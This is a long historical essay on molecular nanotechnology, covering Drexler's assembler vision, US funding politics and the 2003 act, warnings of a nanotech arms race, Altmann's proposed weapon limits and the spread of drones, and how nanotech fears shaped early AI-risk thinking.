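AI has helped the soft route by making protein design much faster, but it has done less for mechanosynthesis. The best example with a microscope is the Oak Ridge system that worked for 25 hours, described in AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). One model finds molecules on a copper surface, and another learns by trial and error which current, voltage and speed will move them into place. The system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb, and measurements showed that electrons in the pattern behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

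This took about 900 moves at roughly a minute each, and a person still sometimes had to repair the tip. The system spares researchers long, tedious work. But it did not have to form any covalent bonds, and each move took some 60 million times as long as an operation in Drexler's factory.

AI could help more with Jones's questions, because most of them first need simulations or detailed designs. These would show which parts keep their shape, how a whole mechanism behaves when everything in it shakes, and whether the motor works. Low-cost, expert calculation by AI might answer several of these questions within a few years, and some of the answers could weaken Drexler's case.

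| Claim | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complex molecular machines can exist | Known, from living cells |
| A tool's motion can decide where a covalent bond forms or breaks | Shown for a few reactions on silicon by Barrera and colleagues, Blue and colleagues and Cowie and colleagues |
| Such chemistry needs a finger for each atom, or a liquid | Refuted by the same experiments |
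| Friction is as low as *Nanosystems* estimates | Contradicted by simulations, where Soft Machines compares the two |
| The method will extend to diamond and many other materials | Unproven |
| Diamond-like gears, pumps and motors will work | Unproven; nobody has built one |
| Tools can run a million times a second with almost no errors | Unproven, and far beyond present results |
| A nanofactory can copy itself | Unproven |

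### The bootstrapping problem

Drexler told Smalley that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" would never produce molecular manufacturing. He was probably right, and this is a large part of why the field stalled. Nobody buys a pattern of 18 carbon atoms, a single molecular gear, or an arm with no raw material to work on. The large benefit comes only when the tools can make more tools. That requires the arm, pump, motor, controls and supply of raw material to work together, and a machine that can make only nine-tenths of its own parts still cannot copy itself.

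Wang compared the field to early computing. Nobody made the builders of ENIAC, the room-sized computer of 1945, prove that their work would lead to a handheld supercomputer. But ENIAC was useful as soon as it ran, because the US Army needed its calculations, and later computers were worth their cost too.

Some steps toward molecular manufacturing are useful in themselves. Hydrogen lithography helps physicists make quantum devices, and the CBN researchers mention quantum devices and molecular electronics as uses for their method. Customers for these uses want a few atoms in exactly the right place, can wait hours for them, and don't need moving parts, so their money will not necessarily pay for the speed or machinery that a factory requires. The National Research Council saw a similar problem with computer chips. If chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would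 reach atomic dimensions in about 2046, but silicon transistors would stop working before then, and chipmakers might have no reason to continue.

The same arithmetic explains why the people who warned of an arms race thought progress could be sudden. Suppose a team built one arm, with everything it needed to copy itself, and each copy took 23 days. Going from one arm to the 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> of a nanofactory would take 52 doublings, or a little over three years, even at that slow pace. Before the first copy, the team might have spent decades with almost nothing to sell.

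## Why did public money go elsewhere?

Few companies will pay for decades of work with almost nothing to sell in the meantime, so anyone who wanted to build a nanofactory probably needed a government. The US government started spending heavily on nanotechnology while Drexler's supporters were asking it to. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) puts the initiative's total funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request. Little or none of that money went to work on assemblers.

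Drexler and his allies say mainstream scientists and businesses pushed molecular manufacturing aside to protect their own funding. Critics reply that nobody had a workable first experiment to fund. Lobbyists did work against molecular manufacturing in 2003, but by then federal money had been going to other kinds of nanotechnology for more than a decade.

### From Drexler's word to a federal programme

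*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray 2005) credits Drexler with bringing nanotechnology to the attention of American politicians. At the 1992 hearing where Gore asked him for a timetable, Drexler said that building things molecule by molecule could be cleaner and more efficient than any existing method.

But other researchers already had the grants. Roco joined the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1990 and soon helped set up a programme on making nano-sized particles, which had about $3 million in 1991. That year, Japan's trade ministry pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology that would help the country's electronics companies. By 1997, US agencies were spending $115 million a year on nanotechnology.

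Roco spent the next two years turning this scattered work into a national programme. In March 1999 he took a plan costing about $500 million to two of President Clinton's advisers. That June, Smalley told a House committee that nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science". He meant that the money would go to many separate researchers rather than to one or two national laboratories.

This was a large part of the plan's appeal. Budgets for physics, chemistry and engineering had stagnated in the 1990s, and Senator Trent Lott hoped that some of the new facilities would go to states like his own Mississippi. Molecular manufacturing was much harder to sell this way. Drexler wanted a coordinated effort with a single goal, which would have been more like the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993. The collider's opponents had complained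 that it would benefit one state and a small group of physicists.

The official definition of nanotechnology also suited a broad coalition. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described the field as controlling matter "atom by atom, or molecule by molecule", which an assembler would do. But *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Roco, 2005) defined it as work at about 1 to 100 nanometres that gives materials, devices or systems new properties because of their small structure, a definition that includes sunscreen particles. Drexler complained in 2004 that the broad definition let specialists attach unrelated research to a grand vision.

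Clinton announced the NNI at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. According to the American Institute of Physics, he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had asked four decades earlier what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Clinton then asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the Library of Congress stored in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find a tumour of only a few cells. None of these needs an assembler. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) gave the proposed increase as $227 million, or 84 per cent. Congress approved most of it that autumn.

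### The 2003 act

Three years later, the House of Representatives voted 405 to 19 for a bill that would have ordered an official study of Drexler's idea. Under the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, as the House passed it, the National Academy of Sciences would have identified the main barriers to molecular manufacturing and tried to reach a consensus on whether it was feasible. If it was, the reviewers would also have estimated when it might work on a commercial scale and recommended a research agenda.

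The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which President George W. Bush signed that December, requires no such study. Congress asked instead whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure without a machine to place them. Chemists could already make structures this way, so several commentators wondered what there was to study.

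Congress dropped the question of whether anyone could build self-replicating nanoscale machines but kept a separate study of responsible development, which was to cover such machines, their release into the environment and defensive technologies. The act also required the programme to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". According to SpaceNews, Representative Brad Sherman had raised the subject of non-human intelligence in committee.

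The change of wording followed lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) includes statements from both sides. The journalist Howard Lovy reports there that Nathan Tinker, the group's executive vice president, told him its leaders had complained to Senator John McCain's staff about the study. They wanted the government to focus on technologies with fairly clear market potential within about 15 years and a "better return on investment". The group's director, F. Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. Tinker's account is more believable, since he had little reason to invent a story that critics would hold against his own organisation. It shows that the Alliance asked for the change, though McCain's staff may have had other reasons for making it.

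Losing the study proposed in the House bill did less damage than Drexler's supporters feared. The study would have paid for a review, not laboratory work. The National Research Council's committee examined molecular manufacturing anyway, and it was too cautious about the technology's performance to have given the House a date for its arrival.

### Where the money went

The act authorised about $3.7 billion for five civilian agencies over four years, with the annual amount rising from $810 million in 2005 to just over $1 billion in 2008. Actual federal spending, which also includes defence and medical research, kept growing long after that. The figures below come from different stages of the budget process, so they show the trend more reliably than exact year-to-year changes.

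| Fiscal year | US nanotechnology funding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $115 million | Spending, from McCray |
| 2000 | About $270 million | Implied by the White House figures |
| 2001 | $465 million | Approved by Congress, from McCray |
| 2004 | Almost $1 billion | Spending, from McCray |
| 2024 | $2.25 billion | Spending, from the National Science and Technology Council |
| 2025 | $2.12 billion | Estimate, from the same source |
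| 2026 | $1.45 billion | Request, from the same source |

Officials produce these totals by adding up what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology from its own budget. The total can therefore rise when an agency relabels existing work. NASA's recent figures, for instance, include activities that it did not report in earlier years. The label is also broad. In 2023 the small-business grants listed under nanotechnology included anti-fog coatings for space helmets and peptides for controlling invasive ants.

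The National Science and Technology Council divides the money into foundational research, applications, infrastructure, education and responsible development. It has no category for molecular manufacturing, so nobody can calculate its exact share from the official tables. Adam Keiper, who followed the dispute for The New Atlantis, wrote some years after the 2006 review that none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute makes the weaker claim that the "large majority" was not aimed at it. Jones replied to Keiper that the NNI had no doubt funded some experiments that used scanning microscopes to carry out chemical reactions.

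The disagreement is mostly about what counts as funding for assemblers. A physicist who removes single hydrogen atoms to make a quantum device may develop a technique that assembler designers could use, without having any interest in assemblers. The share of funding for assemblers themselves was zero or close to it. The share for useful techniques was probably small, though even 1 per cent of the NNI's total would have been $470 million.

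### Politics or a lack of experiments?

In 2004, Keiper argued in The New Atlantis that Congress believed it was paying for Drexler's vision. He quoted Representative Michael Burgess, who told the House that the world was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Some politicians evidently had something like assemblers in mind, but Lott wanted facilities for Mississippi, and computer-chip companies had their own reasons to lobby for the NNI.

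Jones called the story of a hijacked programme "hugely misleading", and he is right at least about the money. The NSF was funding nanoparticle research a decade before the NNI began, so chemists and materials scientists did not have to take funding from Drexler, although they did take over some things from him, mainly the word "nanotechnology".

Drexler had not tested the system himself either. MIT Technology Review reports that at his institute's conference in November 1998, he joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because "I haven't applied for any". Keiper later pointed out that there were no grants, but this would be true whether reviewers had rejected good proposals or nobody had submitted any. Rejected applications, with the reviewers' comments, would help show which had happened.

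The political explanation is more convincing for the years after 2006. By then, an official committee had called for exploratory experiments, which would have cost very little by the NNI's standards. About three years later, a commentary carried by the Foresight Institute complained that no federal document had acknowledged the committee's conclusions on molecular manufacturing. Scientific doubts cannot fully explain this, because the committee had recommended the experiments to settle those doubts.

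IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* took the critics' side. It noted that Moriarty had won British public money for his experiments, and that Google and NASA were funding Singularity University, which taught people about the technology's possible results. It asked why supporters who could raise money for teaching couldn't raise it for experiments. The comparison with Singularity University is weak, since courses are cheaper than low-temperature microscopes and can't fail in the same way. Moriarty's grant is better evidence, but it also counts against the critics, because it shows that a workable first experiment existed and that reviewers would support one, even from a sceptic. Oyabu's group had already done a similar experiment in 2003.

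The slow progress of privately funded companies suggests that politics was not the main obstacle, because a trade group in Washington cannot stop a company from spending its own money. By 1999 a start-up called Zyvex had set out to build Drexler's assembler, and it has not built one. CBN Nano Technologies seems to have taken about 16 years to publish its first experimental results. But neither company's effort approached the scale of the Manhattan Project, so their slow progress does not show what a large public programme would have achieved.

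Other countries were also free to try building an assembler. Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology was being done in the United States, and said that the American quarrel "just isn't relevant" in China, Korea and Japan. Nobody there built an assembler either. Those governments may have copied American priorities to some extent, but Japan committed to electronics in 1991, long before the NNI existed.

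Scientific doubts and the lack of anything to sell along the way applied in every country, so they explain most of the pattern. American politics probably explains why even cheap experiments got so little help after 2006. More support at that point might have brought results like CBN's forward by some years, but it would not have produced a nanofactory by CRN's dates.

### Did the warnings backfire?

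Drexler thought the warnings themselves had reduced support for the field. McCray quotes his charge that the NNI's leaders had neglected molecular machines because "public concern regarding its dangers might interfere with research funding". That concern was mostly about gray goo.

Joy's essay came out in April 2000, a few weeks before a Senate subcommittee discussed the NNI's first budget. At the hearing, Senator Christopher Bond mentioned the "hysteria and fear" about genetically modified food, and the NNI's supporters could easily imagine a similar reaction to nanotechnology. But McCray found no direct evidence that Joy affected the debate in Congress that summer.

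Worry about public opinion continued after the money arrived. In 2003 Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, warned Congress that public opinion could go from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with genetically modified crops. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor sympathetic to Drexler, thought businesses wanted people to get used to stain-resistant trousers before hearing about gray goo or nano-weapons. Smalley had written that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. Drexler quoted the remark in his 2003 open letter and replied that the potential for abuse was a reason for vigorous research.

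The Foresight Institute says that Smalley called assemblers impossible because he feared for government funding after Joy's essay. The timing fits, since he had been much more favourable to the idea in 1997. But he may simply have changed his mind about the chemistry, and his motive doesn't determine whether his objections were correct.

Gray goo gave mainstream scientists a reason to keep their distance from Drexler, but they already had others. One critic called his following a "nanoreligion" in 1991. Drexler also advised a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, which put some researchers off. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew.

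Phoenix and Drexler tried to remove the problem in their 2004 paper, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length. They argued that a nanofactory has no need for small machines that copy themselves on their own. Its parts would be unable to move about, live off natural resources or gradually mutate. CRN made the same case by listing what a runaway replicator would have to fit into one tiny package:

- a way to move through the environment
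- a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light
- a complete set of blueprints, and computers to read them
- the chemistry to turn whatever it found into usable raw material
- the tools to build a copy

An engineer would not add all of these to a factory part by accident. Someone might still combine them on purpose, and CRN worried about blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban anything resembling such a machine. But they thought weapons were the greater danger, because weapons would be "easier to build and more likely to draw investment", and they treated that danger as a problem of military competition and arms control.

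The paper came out the year after Congress settled the wording of the act, so it could not have saved the study. It also left the group with a difficult message for the public, because they were withdrawing their warning about a well-known danger while asking people to worry about one that few had heard of.

There is much less evidence that warnings of an arms race put funders off. Fear of falling behind helped win support for the NNI. In 1999 Clinton's science advisers wrote that the leading country would have "great advantage in the economic and military scene for many decades to come". They were recommending mainstream nanotechnology, which could offer results along the way.

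This fits Gubrud's 1997 prediction about immediate payoffs. Six years later, the NanoBusiness Alliance demanded such payoffs in almost the same terms. Gubrud was a little too pessimistic about how long governments would wait, since Clinton had said that some of the NNI's goals might take twenty years or more. But the NNI could produce papers, patents and products in the meantime. The share of its money going to applications also rose from under 24 per cent in 2016 to over 38 per cent in 2024.

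After the 2003 act passed, supporters of molecular manufacturing tried using the threat of a rival themselves. Rawstern urged readers to ask their representatives for a feasibility study. He warned that if the United States did not do one, "someone else will", but he did not name a country that was trying.

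## Did governments race, and which military warnings came true?

Governments competed over nanotechnology in the 2000s, but mostly for research strength and future markets. There is little sign that any country built nanotechnology weapons because a rival was doing so. Some of the weapons Altmann warned about were built, above all armed drones, but they came more from ordinary electronics and software than from nanotechnology programmes.

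### A contest over research money

In a funding contest, governments pay for research so that their own companies can sell the products. A country that comes second loses sales, but it can usually still buy what the winner makes. In an arms race, states build weapons because they fear each other's, and coming second may be dangerous. Large national budgets are compatible with either, so it is more useful to ask what governments spent the money on and whether one state's military spending led its rivals to raise theirs.

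Governments did respond to each other's civilian programmes. *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2005) says that the United States set up the NNI because it believed it was behind Europe and Japan, which then raised their own spending. By 2003 governments in the United States, Western Europe and Japan were each spending $700 million to $800 million a year. All other countries together spent about the same again.

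Americans sometimes described this as a race they had to win. In *Small Matters*, an article from about 2005 for AFCEA, a military communications association, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute compared it to nuclear weapons and said, "We absolutely have got to win this race." She wanted the military to have the NNI reorganised or to start its own version. In 1991, she and Drexler had published an arms race story in which military planners reason in much the same way.

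Peterson pointed out that research in China cost a sixth as much as in the United States, but she named no country that was building assemblers. In the same article, the market analyst Lawrence Gasman was less worried, saying he knew of no other government that was spending as much as the United States. He probably underestimated foreign spending, since Altmann's figures put Western Europe and Japan at about the same level in 2003.

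Estimates of Chinese spending varied widely. *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (Vandermolen, 2006) cites a 2005 report that China's programme was only $100 million smaller than the NNI, which then had about $1 billion a year. That is hard to reconcile with Altmann's total for the rest of the world two years earlier, unless the Chinese figure was adjusted for lower costs. Altmann found no hard information about Chinese military work. An official list of the ministries on China's nanotechnology committee named no defence body, but it ended with "and so on", and he thought it safe to assume that this included one.

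Russia's language came closer to that of an arms race. Its National Security Concept of 2000 expressed concern about the "growing technological surge of some leading powers" and their ability to create new kinds of weapons. Altmann found no reliable figures for Russian military nanotechnology either. In its best-known commitment, the government created the state corporation Rusnano in 2007 and gave it 130 billion roubles, about $5 billion, to build a commercial industry.

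Japan had one of the largest civilian programmes but had never been very active in military high technology, and Altmann expected that to continue. Britain's defence ministry spent about £1.5 million on nanotechnology research in 2001. It saw no need for a major programme because the rest of the world was already investing so much. A government that believed it was in an arms race would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Germany's defence ministry was funding no nanotechnology research in the narrow sense at the start of 2003, though it had commissioned a study for about €500,000.

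### One large military programme

The United States was the exception. The Department of Defense raised its nanotechnology spending from $70 million in 2000 to $243 million in 2003, and its share of federal nanotechnology spending stayed between a quarter and a third. Part of the money went to a new MIT institute, which imagined a battle suit that would stop bullets, detect injuries and stiffen around wounds. Early press articles suggested that soldiers wearing the suit might leap over six-metre walls, but no army has fielded one.

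Altmann estimated that the United States was spending 4 to 10 times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He had firm figures for very few countries, so he started with Britain's budget, raised it by half and assumed that France and the Netherlands spent about the same. For Russia and China, he assumed that nanotechnology took the same small share of military research as in Britain and France, which gave $2 million for Russia and $1 million for China. After adding 10 to 20 other countries, he arrived at $30 million to $40 million outside the United States. That made the ratio between 6 and 8 to 1, which he widened to between 4 and 10 to 1 to be cautious.

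Altmann's guess for China could be far too low, and the United States would still have spent more on military nanotechnology than the rest of the world combined. For the rest of the world to match it, China would have had to spend about $200 million, a fifth of what Altmann assumed was its entire military research budget. The American figure may also be too low. Official tables listed about $101 million for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, but Altmann found 36 DARPA programmes related to nanotechnology in a narrow sense. Their budgets totalled $468 million, though some of that money paid for other work.

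An arms race usually means at least two serious competitors, so a gap this wide does not fit the term. Several of the other countries with money and expertise were American allies, and some of them had chosen to spend very little. Altmann argued that a race might still come. Nanotechnology took only about 0.6 per cent of the American military research budget and perhaps 0.1 per cent elsewhere, so spending had plenty of room to grow, and it tends to rise steeply when a technology moves from research into weapons. He also expected rivals to follow once one country's forces adopted the new technology.

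That was a sensible reason to propose limits early. It also fits Gubrud's view that a race for assemblers would begin only once they seemed about five years away, and they have not yet seemed that close. But it concerns a race that might start later, and the spending figures from 2003 do not show that one was under way.

### What military readers made of the warnings

Some American officers accepted the stronger claims. Thomas Vandermolen, a naval intelligence officer, thought molecular manufacturing might be ten or fifty years away. He expected that arms buildups would take weeks or months once it arrived, and that rapid arms races would break out regularly around the world.

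Vandermolen considered three policies. He rejected a ban because cheating would be hard to detect and almost every country would want the technology. He thought leaving development to the market was even more dangerous. Instead, he adapted a proposal from CRN, in which an international organisation would build the first nanofactory and hand out copies, especially in the poorest regions. The machines would destroy themselves if anyone tried to access their restricted parts.

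He opposed an American monopoly, partly because a national programme might fall behind one that drew on scientists everywhere. But his own plan also depended on winning a race, because it would work only if the international organisation finished before any competing programme. He admitted that keeping the project secure would be "horrendously difficult".

Christopher Hauth (2010), an Air Force lieutenant colonel, used the NNI's much broader definition of nanotechnology in a paper for the Air War College. But he still predicted that Drexler's "general molecular engineering technology" would exist by 2035, which is nine years away. Most of the threats he described were closer to existing research, such as better armour for enemy tanks and tiny tags for tracking people.

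Policy analysts were less convinced. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies reviewed 59 studies of the technology's future in *Nanotechnology* (2008), but could use only about fifteen to assess military and security applications. It listed eight applications that appeared in at least a third of those fifteen, so five studies could be enough to put an application on the list. Most were things like sensors, uniforms, stronger materials and ways to detect or neutralise chemical agents.

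The review said that nanotechnology could lead to the next arms race and that some studies named Russia and China as possible rivals, but it called the outcome "unclear". It considered weapons such as nanobots and gray goo improbable. It also credited gray goo to Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, although Drexler's book had described the idea sixteen years earlier. This suggests that the original warnings had not made much impression on the review's authors.

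The boldest military claim, Jeremiah's comparison with nuclear weapons, was almost twenty years old when Kosal (2014) repeated it in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, but she attributed it to "proponents". She wrote that the idea of a new class of weapons that would alter world politics "remains to be realized". Her examples of current research with military uses included particles that help stop bleeding and materials that generate electricity as a soldier walks. Twelve years later, still no nanotechnology weapon has changed the balance of power.

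### Altmann's seven limits

Altmann estimated when each kind of near-term weapon might become available, but he did not claim that armies would buy it. He also proposed limits in seven areas. The years in the table count from 2005.

| Area | When it might be available | Limit that Altmann proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered battlefield sensors | 2010–2015 | Ban self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm |
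| Metal-free guns and very small missiles | 2010–2015 | Ban both, and keep the treaty on conventional forces in Europe |
| Implants and other body manipulation | 2010–2025, partly unclear | Ten-year moratorium on non-medical uses |
| Armed vehicles and aircraft without crews | 2010–2025 | Ban reusable ones, or at least require a human decision to fire |
| Very small robots | 2010–2025 | Ban mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 cm, with few exceptions |
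| Small satellites used as weapons | 2010–2025 | Ban all space weapons |
| New chemical and biological weapons | From 2010, some after 2025 | Strengthen both treaties and add inspections for biological weapons |

Governments have adopted none of the new international bans, but the harm Altmann feared has varied widely from one area to another.

No army is known to have covered a battlefield with sensors smaller than a millimetre. The loss of privacy Altmann worried about came partly from consumer goods. Apple's AirTag, a tracking disc about 3.2 centimetres wide, went on sale in 2021 to help people find their keys, and stalkers soon used it to follow people. Altmann was wrong to think that civilians would have little need for such small devices. The popularity of fitness trackers and wireless earphones would have made his proposed ban very hard to enforce.

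A nearly metal-free gun appeared when Altmann predicted, but without the nanofibre composites he expected. In 2013 an American group published plans for the Liberator, a pistol that could be 3D-printed almost entirely in plastic. It still needed a nail as a firing pin and used ordinary cartridges. The United States had banned undetectable guns in 1988, requiring guns to contain enough metal to show up on a detector, which is close to a fallback Altmann suggested. The European treaty he wanted to keep has collapsed. Russia withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their participation.

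Altmann wanted the moratorium on body manipulation to give society time to debate it before armies decided for everyone. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in the brains of paralysed patients, a use he supported, but no army is known to put implants in healthy soldiers to make them fight better. France came closest to what he feared in 2020, when a military ethics committee approved research on enhancing soldiers, including with implants. The government was evidently already reasoning as if it were in an arms race, since the defence minister said France had no plans for invasive enhancement but had to prepare for a world in which others had fewer scruples.

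Small satellites have become common. The company Planet photographs most of the Earth's land every day, largely with satellites about the size of a loaf of bread, and it built the early ones with many parts from consumer electronics. In 2022, the United States promised not to carry out tests in which a missile destroys a satellite, and the UN General Assembly then called on other countries to make the same promise. The promise does not cover other kinds of tests or require countries to give up the missiles.

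The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are still in force, although states have violated the chemical one. Syria's government attacked civilians with sarin in 2017, and Russian agents used Novichok in England in 2018. Both nerve agents date from the twentieth century and need no nanotechnology. Nobody is known to have made the weapons Altmann feared most, which would attack only people with particular genes. A group set up by member states worked for three years to strengthen the biological weapons treaty, but the treaty still had no inspection system at the end of 2025.

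### Drones

Altmann's most accurate warning was about armed machines without crews. Few armies had any in 2005, and he noted that the United States would have to take the Hellfire missiles off its Predator drones to comply with the ban he proposed. He included remotely piloted aircraft in the ban because their owners could later convert them to work autonomously, and inspectors could not easily tell the difference from outside. He also predicted that once one country introduced autonomous combat vehicles, others, including allies, would rush to get them. Remotely piloted drones have spread in much the same way. Dozens of countries now have armed ones, and Russia and Ukraine have used them in enormous numbers.

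His proposed ban would have missed many of those drones because it covered only reusable machines. He set that limit to exclude cruise missiles, which many armies already owned. It would also have excluded one of the most common weapons in Ukraine, a small aircraft that an operator flies into the target, where it explodes. These aircraft often have frames 30 to 45 centimetres across, so his separate ban on very small robots would have covered some of them if negotiators had set the size limit at 50 centimetres rather than 20.

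The ban on small robots would also have restricted civilians. Altmann wanted to prohibit toy robots smaller than about 20 centimetres and require amateurs to keep their small robots indoors. Shops now sell flying toys that fit in a hand. By 2013 British soldiers in Afghanistan were scouting with the Black Hornet, a helicopter about 10 centimetres long. Armed robots smaller than a millimetre, which Altmann thought possible in principle, have not appeared. He had warned that very small machines might lack the energy, range or carrying capacity to be useful.

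How much of this counts as a success for nanotechnology forecasts depends on the definition of nanotechnology. Altmann included microelectronics, and the chips in a drone have parts far smaller than 100 nanometres, so by his definition drones depend on nanotechnology. But chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before the NNI began and had paying customers for each new generation, so they would almost certainly have continued without the NNI.

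Cheap drones also needed light batteries, small cameras, motion sensors and satellite navigation, which the markets for phones and hobby aircraft had made affordable. Autonomous drones also need software that can recognise targets. Altmann himself wrote that the problems of armed robots were "mostly independent" of nanotechnology, apart from the computing power. Groups of hundreds of drones now fly on lithium batteries, although Kosal thought in 2014 that ordinary batteries would not be enough and swarms would need new miniature generators.

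Altmann expected armies to borrow quickly from civilian work on computers, energy storage and perhaps toy robots. But he thought the military would probably pay to develop very small robots, and that a civilian market might follow if costs fell. Small drones often moved from civilian to military use instead, and many Ukrainian units started with consumer camera drones.

### From nanotechnology to robot arms control

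Altmann and Gubrud co-wrote a 2002 paper on the risks of military nanotechnology, and both later concentrated on autonomous weapons. In 2009 Altmann helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small, largely academic group that Gubrud also joined. The committee helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013.

They applied their earlier worry about crisis instability to autonomous weapons. Altmann had argued in 2005 that such weapons, facing each other at close range, would have to react so fast that an accident or a false alarm could start a war. Gubrud saw much the same danger in assembler-built forces mixed together at sea, but Altmann's scenario requires only fast software and weapons within reach of each other.

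In 2005 Altmann thought it practically impossible to verify that a person, rather than a program, would decide when to fire, because an army could easily change the software after an inspection. In 2013 he and Gubrud proposed that armies keep tamper-proof records of each attack, so that a government accused of cheating could show that a person had made the decision. Such records could help settle an accusation afterwards, but they would not stop a government from switching to autonomous operation during a war.

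Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. The latest conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but the conference made no commitment to binding ones. The convention that hosts the talks has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

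Altmann argued for acting early because governments find it much harder to give up a weapon once their forces have it. It is too late to do that for remotely piloted drones, but it may still be possible for weapons that choose their own targets. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet in widespread use.

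## How did these warnings shape early thinking about AI risk?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom probably did more than anyone else to spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but in the early 2000s both thought nanotechnology was a more likely cause of extinction than AI. Both also cited Gubrud's 1997 paper, so they knew of the warnings about a nanotechnology race. It is less clear how much those warnings shaped their later thinking about AI, because some of the similar ideas may have come from other sources.

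### Assemblers and thinking machines together

Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that replicating assemblers and thinking machines both threatened people and life on Earth. He worried partly about who would own the machines. Rulers have always needed people to grow food, run factories and fight, which limits how badly rulers can treat them. A state with capable robots would no longer need them and could get rid of anyone it chose.

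He also distinguished "technical AI", which would design things, from "social AI", which would converse like a person. Technical AI mattered more to his forecasts because he expected automated engineering to speed up the design of weapons and shields.

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* is one of the earliest known texts to use the term "artificial general intelligence". He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a person. He didn't think they had to be conscious or resemble a brain.

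Gubrud argued that people, rather than materials or technology, had limited how many weapons the Cold War powers built. Engineers get tired and go home, and soldiers resist being sent into senseless wars. Once computers replaced them all, a government could order its war machine into action "without delay or resistance". Gubrud added that a fully automated industry can in principle build a copy of itself. This would be much slower than with assemblers, so a short head start would matter less, but the pressure to start first would be similar. His argument for arms race instability could therefore hold even if assemblers turned out to be impossible.

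He thought the worst case would be for both technologies to arrive together, or for assemblers to arrive after advanced AI. The AI would then speed up the design of the new machines, and governments might have no time to react. If assemblers came early, people would have longer to get used to the idea of self-copying factories. Yudkowsky and Bostrom read the same paper and wanted advanced AI to come first.

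### Building AI to beat nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer of about twenty when he published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), his plan for making a machine smarter than people. He wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005.

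He chose those dates by estimating when each technology would arrive if nobody changed the pace of work on it. He put AI at 2020. He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and even odds of arriving by 2012, a date he then moved to 2010 or earlier. He saw no use in uploading human minds into computers, because he didn't expect it to be possible until 2040. He expected AI ten years after nanotechnology, but thought it would be fairly easy to speed up.

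He moved the nanotechnology date partly because of "announced massive investments". If he meant the government programmes of the time, he took funding for mainstream nanotechnology as a sign that assemblers were near.

Yudkowsky worried about gray goo, but considered "nanowar" far more likely and far more deadly. He expected powerful organisations to develop military uses as fast as they could and then use them for blackmail or attack. He listed *Nanotechnology and International Security* among the arguments that had convinced him. He admitted that he found it difficult to picture the descent into chaos step by step, or to say what nanotechnology could do at each stage.

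The plan also covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. He suggested space stations where some people could survive, and a seed AI designed in advance to run on the very powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI", and he looked at how Drexler's Foresight Institute was organised when planning his own institute. His Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the critical 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel describes the danger from nanotechnology as a substantial part of the case for founding it.

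Yudkowsky's own account makes the fear sound less decisive. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that he already wanted to build AI when he joined an argument about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Some participants thought defence would be easy, and spoke of unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. By the end he had noticed, for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. This made his existing plan urgent, and he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", as he had been planning to do anyway, "but now, with a different reason".

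### What the plan left out

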